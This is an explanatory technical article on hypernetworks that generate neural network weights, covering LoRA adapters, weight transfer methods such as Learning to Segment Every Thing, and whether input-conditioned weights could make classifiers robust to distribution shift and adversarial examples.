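# Predicting a neural network's weights from its input, and whether this makes the network robust

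## What does it mean for a network to predict another network's weights?

A hypernetwork, or weight generator, is a neural network whose output is used as weights in a second neural network, called the main network, which does the actual task. *Hypernetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) introduced the name, though Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed in the early 1990s that one network could change another's weights. Researchers have since used weight generators to adapt image editors and language models to a task, a document or a single question without retraining them each time. A few have also proposed using them for protection, on the idea that a generator could supply weights that handle an unfamiliar or deliberately altered input better than the main network's own.

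A network's weights are the numbers it learns. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. During training, an optimiser runs labelled examples through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are (the loss) and adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. An ordinary network's weights stay fixed after training, so it processes a review of a novel and a review of a car with the same weights. Such a network is called a static model.

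### The general formula

With x for the input, θ for the stored weights and y for the output, a static model computes y = f(x; θ). A weight generator h adds a term:

y = f(x; θ + h(c))

Here c is the conditioning signal, the generator's input, and h(c) is the weight update, often written Δθ. If θ is zero, the generator produces all the weights. Chauhan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning*, write this case as F(X; H(C; Φ)), where Φ is the generator's own weights, the only weights that training adjusts. Each value of c gives a different main network, so a single Φ encodes a family of related networks. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) describes this as a soft form of weight sharing.

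The case that matters most for robustness is c = x, where the generator works from the very input that the main network is about to process:

y = f(x; θ + h(x))

A network with input-conditioned weights uses its input twice, as the thing to classify or answer and as the source of the weights. But θ and Φ both stay fixed after training, so the generator and main network together are still one fixed function of x. This function is more complicated than f alone, and only experiments can show whether the added complexity makes it safer.

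### What the generator reads, what it emits and how often it runs

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, list the inputs people have given to generators: task descriptions, class labels, random noise, the main network's architecture and the input image. Given a task label, a generator can produce one set of weights for translation and another for summarising. Given random noise, it produces different weights on every draw, and the spread of the resulting answers roughly measures the model's uncertainty. A generator can also work from a few examples from one domain (a source or kind of data, such as reviews of baby products) or from another network's activations, the intermediate values passed between its layers. *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025) writes dynamic generators as W = h(a), where a is either the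 previous layer's activations or the raw input.

The generator's output varies just as much. A generator can produce all the weights of a tiny main network, but doing so for a large one makes the generator itself too large. Chauhan and colleagues point out that the generator's last layer needs m × n weights, where n is the number of weights to produce and m is the width of the layer before. If the main network has a million weights and that layer has 100 units, the last layer needs 100 million weights.

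One way to avoid this is to predict a mask, a set of multipliers for weights that the main network already has. *HyperNetworks with statistical filtering for defending adversarial examples* (Sun, Ozay and Okatani, 2017) predicts such a mask for image classifiers. Its generator computes maps from the mean and variance of the input and of the intermediate features, then multiplies the classifier's weights by these maps element by element. A mask also fits the general formula, since multiplying a weight w by m is the same as adding (m − 1)w to it.

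Language models mostly use a LoRA adapter instead, which stores the update to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The two matrices share a small dimension r, called the rank. A full update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries, while an adapter of rank 8 has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 256 times fewer.

Generators also differ in how often they run. A generator that works from a task description runs once, and the weights it produces are used for every later input. The static hypernetwork of Ha and colleagues works from a learned description of each layer and produces the same weights every time, while their dynamic version produces new weights at every step of a sequence. An input-conditioned generator runs once per input. In *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (Khan, Ramji and colleagues, 2026), this adds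 one forward pass per question through a generator of about 300 million weights, for main language models of one to four billion weights.

This choice also determines who can influence the weights. If c is a task label that the operator sets, someone who tampers with an input cannot change the weights. If c = x, the tampered input goes to the generator as well as the main network, so it can change the weights.

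### How much a single input reveals

Two recent language-model studies suggest that a single input carries some information useful for choosing a network's weights.

*MoEGen* (Zeng, Lu et al., 2026) turns each prompt into a vector with a frozen text encoder. For each adapted matrix, a small router uses that vector to pick two of eight short learned codes, and a shared hypernetwork expands them into the A half of a LoRA adapter. The B half stays the same for all prompts. With this method, LLaMA-3-8B averaged 87.9% accuracy on eight commonsense reasoning benchmarks, against 80.8% with ordinary LoRA. However, ordinary LoRA was the weakest static method tested, and the gain over the best one was only 1.1 points, or 0.8 points on a newer model, Qwen3-8B.

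Khan and colleagues feed the main model's internal representation of a question to a generator, which outputs a complete LoRA adapter. They call the problem "underdetermined" because several updates might lead to a good answer, and the question alone may not be enough to tell which is best. Their results support this. A generator trained to produce one adapter directly did worse than ordinary LoRA on three of five models. On Qwen3-1.7B, it scored 41.3% against 46.0%, averaged over seven benchmarks. When they trained the generator to predict a range of plausible adapters and used the average of that range, it beat ordinary LoRA on all five models, scoring 48.4% on Qwen3-1.7B.

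They also generated adapters for half the questions in each benchmark, averaged them, and used the averaged adapter on the other half without running the generator again. It remained effective, so at least part of what the generator extracts from a question seems to concern the kind of question, and a generator that ran once per task could probably have supplied that part. In both studies, the scores come from ordinary test questions that nobody had altered to mislead the model.

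### A worked example with two features

A toy classifier of reviews has two input features, x1 and x2. x1 is 1 if the review calls the product unpredictable and −1 if it calls it predictable. x2 is 0 if the product is a novel and 1 if it is a car. Readers like unpredictable novels but drivers dislike unpredictable cars, so the correct label is the sign of x1 for novels and the opposite sign for cars.

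A fixed linear rule scores a review as w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b and predicts a favourable review when the score is positive. No values of w1, w2 and b classify all four cases correctly. The two kinds of novel require w1 + b > 0 and −w1 + b < 0, and subtracting the second from the first gives w1 > 0. The two kinds of car require w1 + w2 + b < 0 and −w1 + w2 + b > 0, and the same subtraction gives w1 < 0, which is a contradiction.

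Now let a generator read the review and produce the weights w(x) = (1 − 2·x2, 0). The score becomes x1(1 − 2·x2).

- For the unpredictable novel, (1, 0), the weights are (1, 0) and the score is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, a favourable review.
- For the unpredictable car, (1, 1), the weights are (−1, 0) and the score is 1 × (1 − 2) = −1, an unfavourable one.

The network also gets the predictable novel and the predictable car right. In the notation of the general formula, the stored weights are θ = (1, 0) and the update is h(x) = (−2·x2, 0). The main network is still a linear rule, and the generator flips the rule's sign for cars.

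The score multiplies out to x1 − 2·x1·x2, which a static network with a hidden layer can also learn on these four cases. The generator lets a simple main network treat each case by its own rule.

### Distribution shift

If the toy classifier had been trained only on novels, it would have learned the rule "unpredictable is good" and failed on cars. This is an example of distribution shift, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines as a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data in use, p_train ≠ p_test. The inputs may change while the correct answer for each input stays the same (covariate shift), the proportions of the labels may change (label shift), or the correct answer for the same input may change (concept shift). If the model's only input is the word "unpredictable", moving from novels to cars is concept shift. If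 the model also has x2, the correct rule stays the same and only the mix of products changes.

For real data, the standard collection of examples is *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020). *WILDS* treats a dataset as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, wildlife cameras or regions of the world. Some of its tests use domains that were absent from training, such as tissue slides from a new hospital. Others use the training domains in different proportions and score the model on its worst domain. A model that identified land use from satellite images reached 55.3% accuracy on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa.

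A shift in the data does not always reduce accuracy much. Koh and colleagues left the shift between product categories in Amazon reviews out of the benchmark because accuracy did not drop appreciably. They also cite earlier findings that a model can withstand artificial image corruptions and still fail on a different dataset. A claim that a method makes a model "robust" therefore means little unless we know which change in the data was tested.

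### Adversarial examples and the limit on their size

Unlike distribution shift, adversarial examples involve an attacker, who slightly alters an input to make the model get it wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes these inputs as similar to the original by some measure of distance, but with the model's prediction changed to what the attacker wants. If the input is an image, a person still recognises the original object.

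Given an input x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the alteration δ that makes the loss L(f(x + δ; θ), y) as large as possible while keeping δ within a small limit. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the input, much as training uses it to adjust the weights. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and, after each, moves the input back within the limit if necessary.

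Researchers most commonly define a "small" change δ by its ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single number in the input: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after rescaling, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Aleksander Madry and colleagues made this the usual limit for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Researchers generally allow 4/255 on the larger images of ImageNet.

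The ℓ2 norm instead measures the total length of the alteration, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so changing each one by the full 8/255 produces an alteration of ℓ2 length about 1.7, well over that limit.

None of this carries over neatly to text, because words are discrete and can't be changed by 3%. NIST notes that an altered text must also preserve the original's meaning. Attackers typically swap in synonyms or misspell words, and the limit on changes is either a count of changed words or a judgement about meaning. This makes results on text defences harder to compare with one another than results on images.

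### Measuring robustness, and training for it

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is the share on inputs that an attack has altered within the limit. Robust accuracy always refers to a particular attack, and a stronger attack can only lower it, so any published figure is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that has become the standard test, and ran it on more than 50 defended models. According to *Auto-ART*, the originally reported robust accuracies were often more than ten points too high.

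The defence with the best record on these tests is adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples made against it. Formally, the optimiser looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

where ε is the size limit and E is the average over the training data. At each step an attack first finds a damaging δ for the current weights (the inner maximum), and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered input, with its correct label (the outer minimum). The result is a static model. It has one set of weights that must serve for clean and altered inputs alike.

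Adversarial training is slower than ordinary training because it has to generate attacks, and it lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the drop in clean accuracy for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The 98 CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 limit averaged 87.5% clean and 53.4% robust accuracy. The most robust of them reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier scores 99.5% on clean images. Some of that gap comes from architecture. Adversarially trained models averaged 7.6 points lower clean accuracy than ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

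These figures are part of the reason input-conditioned weights are appealing. If a generator could change the weights only for altered inputs, the model might gain robustness and keep its accuracy on clean inputs.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights, and can compute exact gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can usually only submit inputs and see the outputs. Even so, NIST reports that recent black-box methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

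In a transfer attack, an attacker who can't access a model's gradients builds adversarial examples on a substitute model whose gradients are available, then uses them on the real one. This works because different models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. An attacker designs an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the defence. NIST asks for tests of this kind because the field has a long history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed strong ones.

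A weight generator makes it easy to mistake a transfer attack for a white-box attack. An attacker might have every weight in θ and build the attack against f(x; θ) without knowing that h exists. This is a white-box attack on the main network, but only a transfer attack on the complete system f(x; θ + h(x)), built on a substitute that shares most of the system's weights. A good score against this attack doesn't show how the system would perform if the attacker also took gradients through the generator.

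### The task facing an input-conditioned defence

A generator used as a defence receives only x′ = x + δ, without the clean x or δ separately. From this it has to produce an update h(x′) for which f(x′; θ + h(x′)) is still correct. Even the non-adversarial questions that Khan and colleagues used did not determine a single best update, and here an attacker chooses the input.

The review classifier shows how this can go wrong. Suppose x1 and x2 are now estimates that an attacker can shift by up to ε each. While ε is below 0.5, the attacker's worst move against the unpredictable novel at (1, 0) is to shift it to (1 − ε, ε). The score becomes (1 − ε)(1 − 2ε), which is still positive. Once ε passes 0.5, the attacker can raise x2 enough to make the generated weight negative, and raising x1 then lowers the score. At ε = 0.6 the worst point is (1.6, 0.6), with a score of 1.6 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.32.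 With the static weights (1, 0), the novel's score never falls below 1 − ε, which is 0.4 at ε = 0.6, and it stays positive until ε reaches 1. The generator classifies the cars correctly, which those static weights never do, but it also gives the attacker a second feature that can change the score.

The example shows only that the danger exists, and nobody can work out the worst case by hand in a network with thousands of inputs. For larger networks, the question is whether a generator given only the altered input can produce weights that still give the right answer. Learn2Weight, a defence for text classifiers, works only if the generator can do this. The harder question is whether it still can when the attacker accounts for the generator when choosing δ.

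## Can weights learned for one task be turned into weights for another?

Learn2Weight builds on computer-vision research in which a function turns one set of weights into another. That research aimed to reduce the labeling needed and had little to do with robustness. To train an image classifier, annotators only have to name what each picture shows. For a detector, they have to draw a box around every object, and for an instance segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, they have to trace a mask of each one. *The surprising impact of mask-head architecture on novel class segmentation* (Birodkar, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reports that a mask took annotators about 80 seconds on COCO, a benchmark with 80 classes of everyday objects, while a fast way of drawing boxes takes 7 seconds. Many classes therefore have names or boxes but no masks.

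The early layers of these networks turn an image into a list of features z. The last layer has one weight vector w_c for each class c and scores the class as w_c · z, so everything in that layer that is specific to zebras is in one vector. If a function could turn the vector for classifying zebras into the vector for detecting them, nobody would need to draw boxes around zebras in the training images.

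### From classifier to detector

Hoffman, Guadarrama and colleagues (2014), in *LSDA*, tried this with 200 classes, using image labels for all of them and boxes for only 100. They first trained a classifier on everything, then fine-tuned it into a detector on the classes with boxes, and recorded how each of those classes' weights changed (δ). A class j without boxes gets its classifier weights plus the average change of the k classes whose classifier weights are most similar:

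W_j(detector) = W_j(classifier) + (1/k) · Σ δ_i, summed over the k nearest classes i

Suppose the classifier vector for "zebra" is (1.0, 2.0), and that fine-tuning changed the vector for "horse" by (0.4, −0.2) and the vector for "cow" by (0.2, 0.0). The average change is (0.3, −0.1), and adding it to the zebra classifier gives a predicted zebra detector of (1.3, 1.9).

The predicted weight changes improved detection very little. The score here is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a detector finds most objects with few false alarms. On the 100 classes without boxes, the plain classifier scored 10.31. Fine-tuning the layers that all classes share and adding a "background" class raised this to 15.85. Adding the predicted weight changes raised it only to 16.15, while a detector trained with boxes for all 200 classes reached 26.25.

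### From a few examples to many

LSDA borrows its weight changes from similar classes, while *Learning to Learn* (Wang and Hebert, 2016) trains a network to predict weight changes. This model regression network predicts the weights that a classifier trained on a handful of images would have if it had been trained on hundreds.

For each of 1,000 classes, they trained one good classifier, w*, on all the class's images and 700 poor ones, w⁰, on 1 to 100 images each. They then trained a four-layer network, T, to predict w* from w⁰, with an extra penalty if the predicted classifier got w⁰'s own training images wrong. For a new class, they trained w⁰ on the few available images, passed it through T, and retrained the classifier on the same images while penalising any drift from T's prediction.

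Wang and Hebert tested T under a distribution shift. T had learned from ImageNet photographs, and the test used webcam pictures of 16 kinds of object, with one labelled picture of each. Ordinary training on the labelled pictures gave 62.28% accuracy, the best rival method 66.30%, and the model regression network 68.47%. The method still needed a labelled picture of every class from the new domain. Wang and Hebert also expected the ideal T to change a classifier's weights less as the number of examples grows, until it leaves a well-trained classifier unchanged.

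Jang, Kim and Kim (2025) extended the idea to whole networks in *Learning from Oblivion*. They fine-tuned a network on smaller and smaller subsets of its training data, then gave the resulting sequence of weights to a hypernetwork, which extrapolated backwards to the weights that a larger dataset might have produced. The hypernetwork has only 9,425 weights because it treats each of the main network's weights separately. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and then adapted to CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy from 92.40% to 93.55%. Fitting a simple logarithmic curve to the sequence instead gave 92.83%, about 0.7 points less than the hypernetwork.

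### From text to a classifier

The vector that describes a class to a weight transfer function does not have to consist of weights. *Write a Classifier* (2016) predicts linear classifiers for species of birds and flowers from written descriptions, with no training images of those species. *Predicting Deep Zero-Shot Convolutional Neural Networks using Textual Descriptions* (Ba, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) does the same from Wikipedia articles. It computes w_c = f(t_c), where f is a neural network and t_c is a vector of word statistics for class c.

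They ran into the size problem that limits all weight generators. Their image features had 4,096 dimensions, so mapping text directly to a classifier of that size would have meant learning millions of weights from a few thousand data points. They compressed the image features to 50 dimensions with a second network, so that f had to produce only 50 weights per class.

CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model that matches images with captions, popularized this approach. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) describes CLIP's text encoder as a hypernetwork that generates the weights of a linear classifier from the class names. CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

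### Learning to Segment Every Thing

The best-known weight transfer function comes from Hu, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Segment Every Thing*. They started from Mask R-CNN, a network with two branches. The box head finds objects and names them, and the mask head then takes the features inside each box and marks the pixels that belong to the object. For each class c, the box head ends in detection weights w_det and the mask head ends in segmentation weights w_seg. Mask R-CNN normally learns both directly, which requires masks for every class. Hu and colleagues predicted one from the other:

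w_seg = T(w_det; θ)

In this formula, θ stands for T's own weights, written as Φ in the previous section's general formula. T is a small two-layer network. Its input is the box head's 5,120 weights for a class (1,024 for recognising the class and 4,096 for adjusting its boxes), and its output is the mask head's 256 weights for that class.

The classes in set A have masks, and those in set B have only boxes. The box head trains on all classes, while the mask head and T train only on A. Because T is the same function for every class, after training it can turn the detection weights of a class in B into segmentation weights, even though the network has had no masks for that class. Hu and colleagues expected this to work because detection weights summarise what a class looks like, so similar classes have similar weight vectors.

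If both heads train together, the mask loss would ordinarily adjust w_det, because the predicted mask depends on w_seg, which depends on w_det. But only classes in A have masks, so their detection weights would come to carry information about shape that the detection weights of B lack, and T would learn to rely on it. Hu and colleagues therefore stop the gradient at w_det, so that the mask loss adjusts θ but not w_det and the detection weights of both groups remain comparable.

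In the main COCO test, A was the 20 classes that COCO shares with an older benchmark, PASCAL VOC, and B was the other 60. Another test swapped A and B. A predicted mask counts as correct if its overlap with the true mask reaches a threshold, and average precision (AP) averages the results over a range of thresholds. The class-agnostic baseline in the table uses one set of mask weights for all classes, so it marks the pixels of whatever object the box contains.

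| Input to T | AP on 60 classes without masks | AP on 20 classes without masks (reverse test) |
|---|---|---|
| None (class-agnostic head) | 14.2 | 21.5 |
| A random vector for each class | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Word vector of the class name | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| Classification weights only | 18.1 | 25.2 |
| Box-adjustment weights only | 19.8 | 25.7 |
| Both kinds of detection weight | 20.2 | 26.0 |
| None (masks for all classes) | 30.7 | 35.0 |

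The random vectors are the most useful control. They give each class its own mask weights, as the real method does, but contain no information about what the class looks like. If T had helped only by adding parameters or by letting weights differ between classes, random vectors would have helped too. Instead, they scored slightly above the baseline in one direction and slightly below it in the other, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise.

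Word vectors, which place words with similar uses near each other, recovered about half of the gain in the main test and almost none in the reverse test. The detection weights did better because they come from pictures. So T learned something general about how a class's appearance relates to its mask. But transfer closed only 6.0 points of the 16.5-point gap to full supervision.

For these comparisons, Hu and colleagues trained the box head first and froze it. When they trained everything together, the class-agnostic baseline rose to 19.2, and transfer scored 22.2 with the stopped gradient and 20.2 without it. Transfer's advantage halved because the better training procedure helped the baseline more. The full model, which adds a second mask predictor shared by all classes, scored 23.7, compared with 33.0 for full supervision. They then applied the method to 3,000 classes from Visual Genome,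 which has no masks to score against, so they could show only sample pictures.

### What transfer costs the classes that already have labels

*Scaling Object Detection by Transferring Classification Weights* (Kuen, Perazzi and colleagues, 2019) applied a learned T to the problem LSDA had addressed. The paper started with a classifier for 5,000 classes and boxes for 500. On 57 new classes, a plain transfer function like Hu's scored 34.94, compared with 25.89 for LSDA. On the 500 classes with boxes, however, it scored 52.87, compared with 59.55 for the ordinary detector. A single T shared by all classes fits each class less well than weights learned for that class alone.

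Kuen and colleagues fixed this with two changes. The longest classifier vector was 28 times the length of the shortest, so they rescaled T's inputs and normalised its intermediate values, which brought the scores to 39.28 on new classes and 58.82 on old ones. They also added a second network that reconstructed the original classifier weights from T's output for all 5,000 classes, including those without boxes. This kept T from discarding information that did not matter for the 500 classes with boxes. The final version scored 41.07 on new classes and 59.59 on old ones, level with the ordinary detector.

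Their normalisation experiments show that a weight generator can itself suffer from distribution shift and give bad weights to a main network that might otherwise have worked. With batch normalisation, which rescales values using statistics from training, the size of T's internal activations varied about 70 times as much for new classes as for the classes it had trained on, and the predicted weights became unreliable. Group normalisation, which does not depend on such statistics, removed the difference.

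### The class-agnostic reply

Birodkar and colleagues questioned whether new classes needed predicted weights at all. They investigated why Hu and colleagues' baseline, a class-agnostic head, had performed so badly.

Much of the trouble came from how Mask R-CNN is trained. Its mask head normally learns from the true boxes together with the detector's own rough guesses at boxes. When Birodkar and colleagues trained it on the true boxes alone, the score on the 60 classes without masks rose from 18.2 to 25.9 with a ResNet-50 backbone (the shared network that extracts features), and from 19.6 to 29.3 with the larger ResNet-101. The score on the 20 classes with masks barely changed. They conjecture that a tight box makes clear which object to outline, whereas a loose one leads the network to memorise the kinds of object it was trained on.

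With the new boxes, replacing the mask head's usual four layers with a 52-layer "hourglass" network, which shrinks the feature map and enlarges it again, raised the score on unseen classes from 29.3 to 34.4. The same change had gained only one point with the old boxes. The best models reached 35.5 and 38.7, against 23.8 for Hu's method, and a model trained on another model's predicted masks reached 40.4. A static head trained only on masks of chairs scored 31.5, higher than a weight transfer function trained on masks of twenty classes.

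The mask head doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two best models also had stronger detectors than Hu's. The fairer comparison, with the same backbone and the ordinary mask head, is 29.3 against 23.8. Image resolution and training time may still have differed, but when Birodkar and colleagues trained the baseline in the old way they got 19.6, close to the 18.5 Hu reported, so these differences probably explain only about a point. Nobody in this exchange tested a weight transfer function on top of the improved head, so it might still add something. But most of the benefit Hu found seems to have come from compensating for a badly trained baseline. Any claim that generated weights help is open to the same doubt until somebody has tuned the static model with equal care.

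### Recent uses

Later work on the idea mostly uses text as the conditioning signal. *Text2Weight* (2025) trains a generator on 36,000 pairs of text descriptions and weights to produce the last two matrices of an image classifier, 16,384 numbers in all. *HyperCLIP* (2024) uses a hypernetwork that takes a task's class names and adjusts part of a small image encoder to suit them. This improved accuracy by up to 3% on ImageNet and 5% on CIFAR-100.

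Converting weights into other weights is now used to keep LoRA adapters usable when the base model changes. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) moves an adapter between image generators by projecting it onto the new model's weight matrices, which doesn't require a learned T.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Heirloom*, studied adapters that hold a phone user's preferences, such as how the user tags films. They used a published mapping to convert such adapters from the language model Phi-3.5-mini to its successor, Phi-4-mini, but the converted adapters performed poorly even before any further fine-tuning. Such mappings need the layers of the two models to correspond, and model upgrades often rearrange them. They preserved the user's accuracy across three upgrades by running the old personalised model on stored inputs and training a new adapter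 to match its outputs.

### Every image of a class gets the same weights

In all these methods, the conditioning signal c in the general formula describes a class, a task or an older model, and the input x plays no part in producing the weights. Hu's T gives one vector for zebras, which the mask head uses for zebras in daylight, in fog or with pixels an attacker has altered. Kuen and colleagues compute all the predicted weights in advance and store them, so the generator doesn't have to run when the detector is in use. CLIP likewise computes its classifier once and reuses it for every image.

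This protects the generator from an attacker who controls only the image, although the attacker can still fool the box head into reporting a different class, and the mask head then uses that class's vector. It also prevents the generator from responding to anything unusual about a particular image, which is what we would want a defence to do.

The generator has to work from the input to produce a different update for each one. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2016) introduced a "learnet", a network that predicts the weights of a second network from a single example of a class. The second network then looks for that class in other images. *Adapters as Data* (2026) lists a more recent, related method that predicts a LoRA adapter from one image. A per-input defence would instead predict the weights from the same input that the network then processes, and that input would have no label.

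That removes the training target the earlier methods relied on. Wang and Hebert could give T a correct answer, w*, because hundreds of images of a class are enough to determine a good classifier for it. A single image isn't enough, just as single questions weren't for Khan and colleagues, so there is no obvious w* for the generator to copy. Its designers have to train it on the main network's final error instead, or build target weights some other way. For example, they can train a separate model for each domain and teach the generator to recognise from one input which model's weights to imitate.

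## How is a weight generator built and trained?

Early weight generators learned from the main network's final error, without target weights to copy. *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991) pairs a slow network, S, with a fast one, F. Training adjusts only S. At each time step, S receives the current input and outputs changes to F's weights, which take effect immediately. F's weights therefore store information about earlier inputs, so F can respond to the same input differently at different times.

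In one experiment the two networks, S and F, had to remember where a car was parked. S briefly received a signal for one of three parking slots, among random distracting signals. At unpredictable later moments F received the question "where is my car?" and had to name the slot. Neither network had a hidden layer, yet the pair learned the task within 6,000 time steps. S learned to strengthen the connection in F that ran from the question to the right slot. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories*, called F's quickly changing weights "fast weights".

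The main engineering problem with weight generators already appears in the 1991 paper. In the simplest design, S has one output for every weight in F, so S has to grow with F. The paper also contains one of the main solutions, which is to give S one output for each unit where a connection in F starts and one for each unit where a connection ends. The change to the weight from unit a to unit b is then the product of the two outputs, s_a × s_b, which today would be called a rank-1 LoRA update. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, S needs 8,192 outputs instead of 16.8 million. On the easier of the two experiments, the product version took 800 steps to learn, against 300 for the simplest design, but F had only three weights there, so the product version could not reduce the number of outputs.

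### Filters made for each image

*Dynamic Filter Networks* (De Brabandere, Jia and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to images. An ordinary convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image, and uses the same filters for every image. In the paper's module, a filter-generating network turns one input into a filter, and a filtering layer applies that filter to the same input or another one.

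In its simplest demonstration, *Dynamic Filter Networks* trained a generator to turn an angle into the 81 weights of a 9 × 9 filter that picks out edges at that angle. The training data contained only images, angles and correctly filtered results, and the network learned the expected filters. In a harder task, the generator took the earlier frames of a video and produced a separate filter for each position in the picture. Applying these filters to the latest frame gave a prediction of the next one. On a standard set of clips of moving handwritten digits, the video model's error was 285.2, against 341.2 for an earlier recurrent network. The video model had 637,361 learned weights, and the earlier network had about 143 million.

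The model could be so small partly because each generated filter worked on a single channel of the image, whereas ordinary layers have many channels. According to *Decoupled Dynamic Filter Networks* (2021), a generator that gives every position its own filters must produce n × c′ × c × k² numbers, for n positions, c input channels, c′ output channels and filters k wide. With a 64 × 64 map, 64 channels in and out, and 3 × 3 filters, that is about 151 million numbers for each image, while an ordinary layer of the same shape stores 36,864. For this reason, people used dynamic filters mostly in tiny networks or in a few layers of larger ones.

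### The 2016 hypernetworks

Ha and colleagues train the generator of their static hypernetwork together with a description of each layer. In their smallest test, a generator with 4,240 weights produced the 12,544 weights of a digit classifier's main layer from a description of four numbers. The classifier reached 99.24% accuracy, compared with 99.28% when it learned that layer's weights directly.

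Reducing the number of learned weights hurt accuracy more on a harder problem. On CIFAR-10, one generator produced the weights for 36 layers of a deep network, which cut the learned weights from 2.236 million to 0.148 million and raised the error rate from 5.66% to 7.23%. Different layers need different kinds of filter, and a small generator shared by all of them can produce only a limited range.

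In the dynamic version, a small recurrent network adjusts a larger one's weights at each step, using the current input and the larger network's state. When predicting the next character of news text, the ordinary network needed 1.312 bits per character and the version with a generator needed 1.265 (lower is better). Layer normalisation, a much simpler standard method that rescales a layer's activations, reached 1.267 without a generator. But the generator did learn something useful of its own, since the two methods did different things inside the network and combining them gave 1.250. On a handwriting task, the generator clearly beat normalisation, and adding normalisation to it made the result worse.

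### Why the output has to be small

The number of weights in a generator's last layer is its number of inputs times its number of outputs. With only 128 inputs, the layer needs about 2.1 billion weights to produce one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and the main network might have several hundred such matrices. If the generator outputs a rank-8 LoRA update to the matrix instead, the last layer needs only about 8.4 million weights.

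The table lists this and the other common remedies for the same matrix, again with 128 units feeding the last layer. The block size and number of stored matrices are only examples.

| What the generator outputs | Numbers per run | Weights in its last layer | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole matrix | 16,777,216 | 2,147,483,648 | None |
| One 64 × 64 block at a time | 4,096 | 524,288 | 4,096 runs, and a learned description of each block |
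| One multiplier for each row | 4,096 | 524,288 | The original matrix |
| Proportions for mixing 8 stored matrices | 8 | 1,024 | 134 million stored weights |
| A rank-8 LoRA update | 65,536 | 8,388,608 | The original matrix |

Ha and colleagues used the block method for their image classifier. They built every filter bank from pieces with 16 input and 16 output channels, so a bank of 32 by 64 channels took eight pieces, each with its own description. Generating one layer at a time is the same method with larger blocks. It lets the generator use a single last layer for the whole main network, as long as the generator also receives a signal identifying which layer to generate.

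A mask with a separate multiplier for every weight is as large as the weight matrix, so generating it saves no memory. Sharing one multiplier across each row makes the mask much smaller. Ha and colleagues did this for their recurrent networks because generating full matrices would have used too much memory. Multiplying a row of a weight matrix by a number has the same effect as multiplying that unit's output by the number before adding the bias. A row mask can therefore be applied to the activations instead of the weights, which takes little computation, but it can only scale a unit's response and can't make the unit respond to a different pattern.

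Mixing stored weights needs the smallest generator but the most storage. *Learning to generate filters for convolutional neural networks* (2018) makes each new filter as a weighted sum of stored base filters, using coefficients computed from features of the image.

The remedies have more in common than the table suggests. If a generator's last layer is linear, its output is always a weighted sum of fixed patterns, one for each unit feeding that layer:

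h(c) = a₁(c)·P₁ + a₂(c)·P₂ + … + a₁₂₈(c)·P₁₂₈ + P₀

The patterns P are the last layer's own weights and biases, and they stay the same for every input. Only the coefficients a depend on c. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes its generator for Google's phone models as a learned set of principal matrices and a function that computes the coefficients. A generator can therefore produce a different update for every input, but each update is a combination of the same 128 patterns. When the output is a LoRA adapter, this holds for the A half and the B half separately. Whether any of these combinations repairs a damaged input depends on the patterns learned in training.

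### Copying trained weights

One way to train a generator is to collect pairs of a conditioning signal c and a good set of weights θ*, and to minimise the squared distance between what the generator produces and those weights:

min over Φ of Σ ‖h(c; Φ) − θ*(c)‖²

Wang and Hebert's model regression network and Learn2Weight both work this way. The objective is simple, and the main network does not have to run during this stage of training. But this approach requires first training a separate model for every c, and the weights may be a poor target even when those models are excellent.

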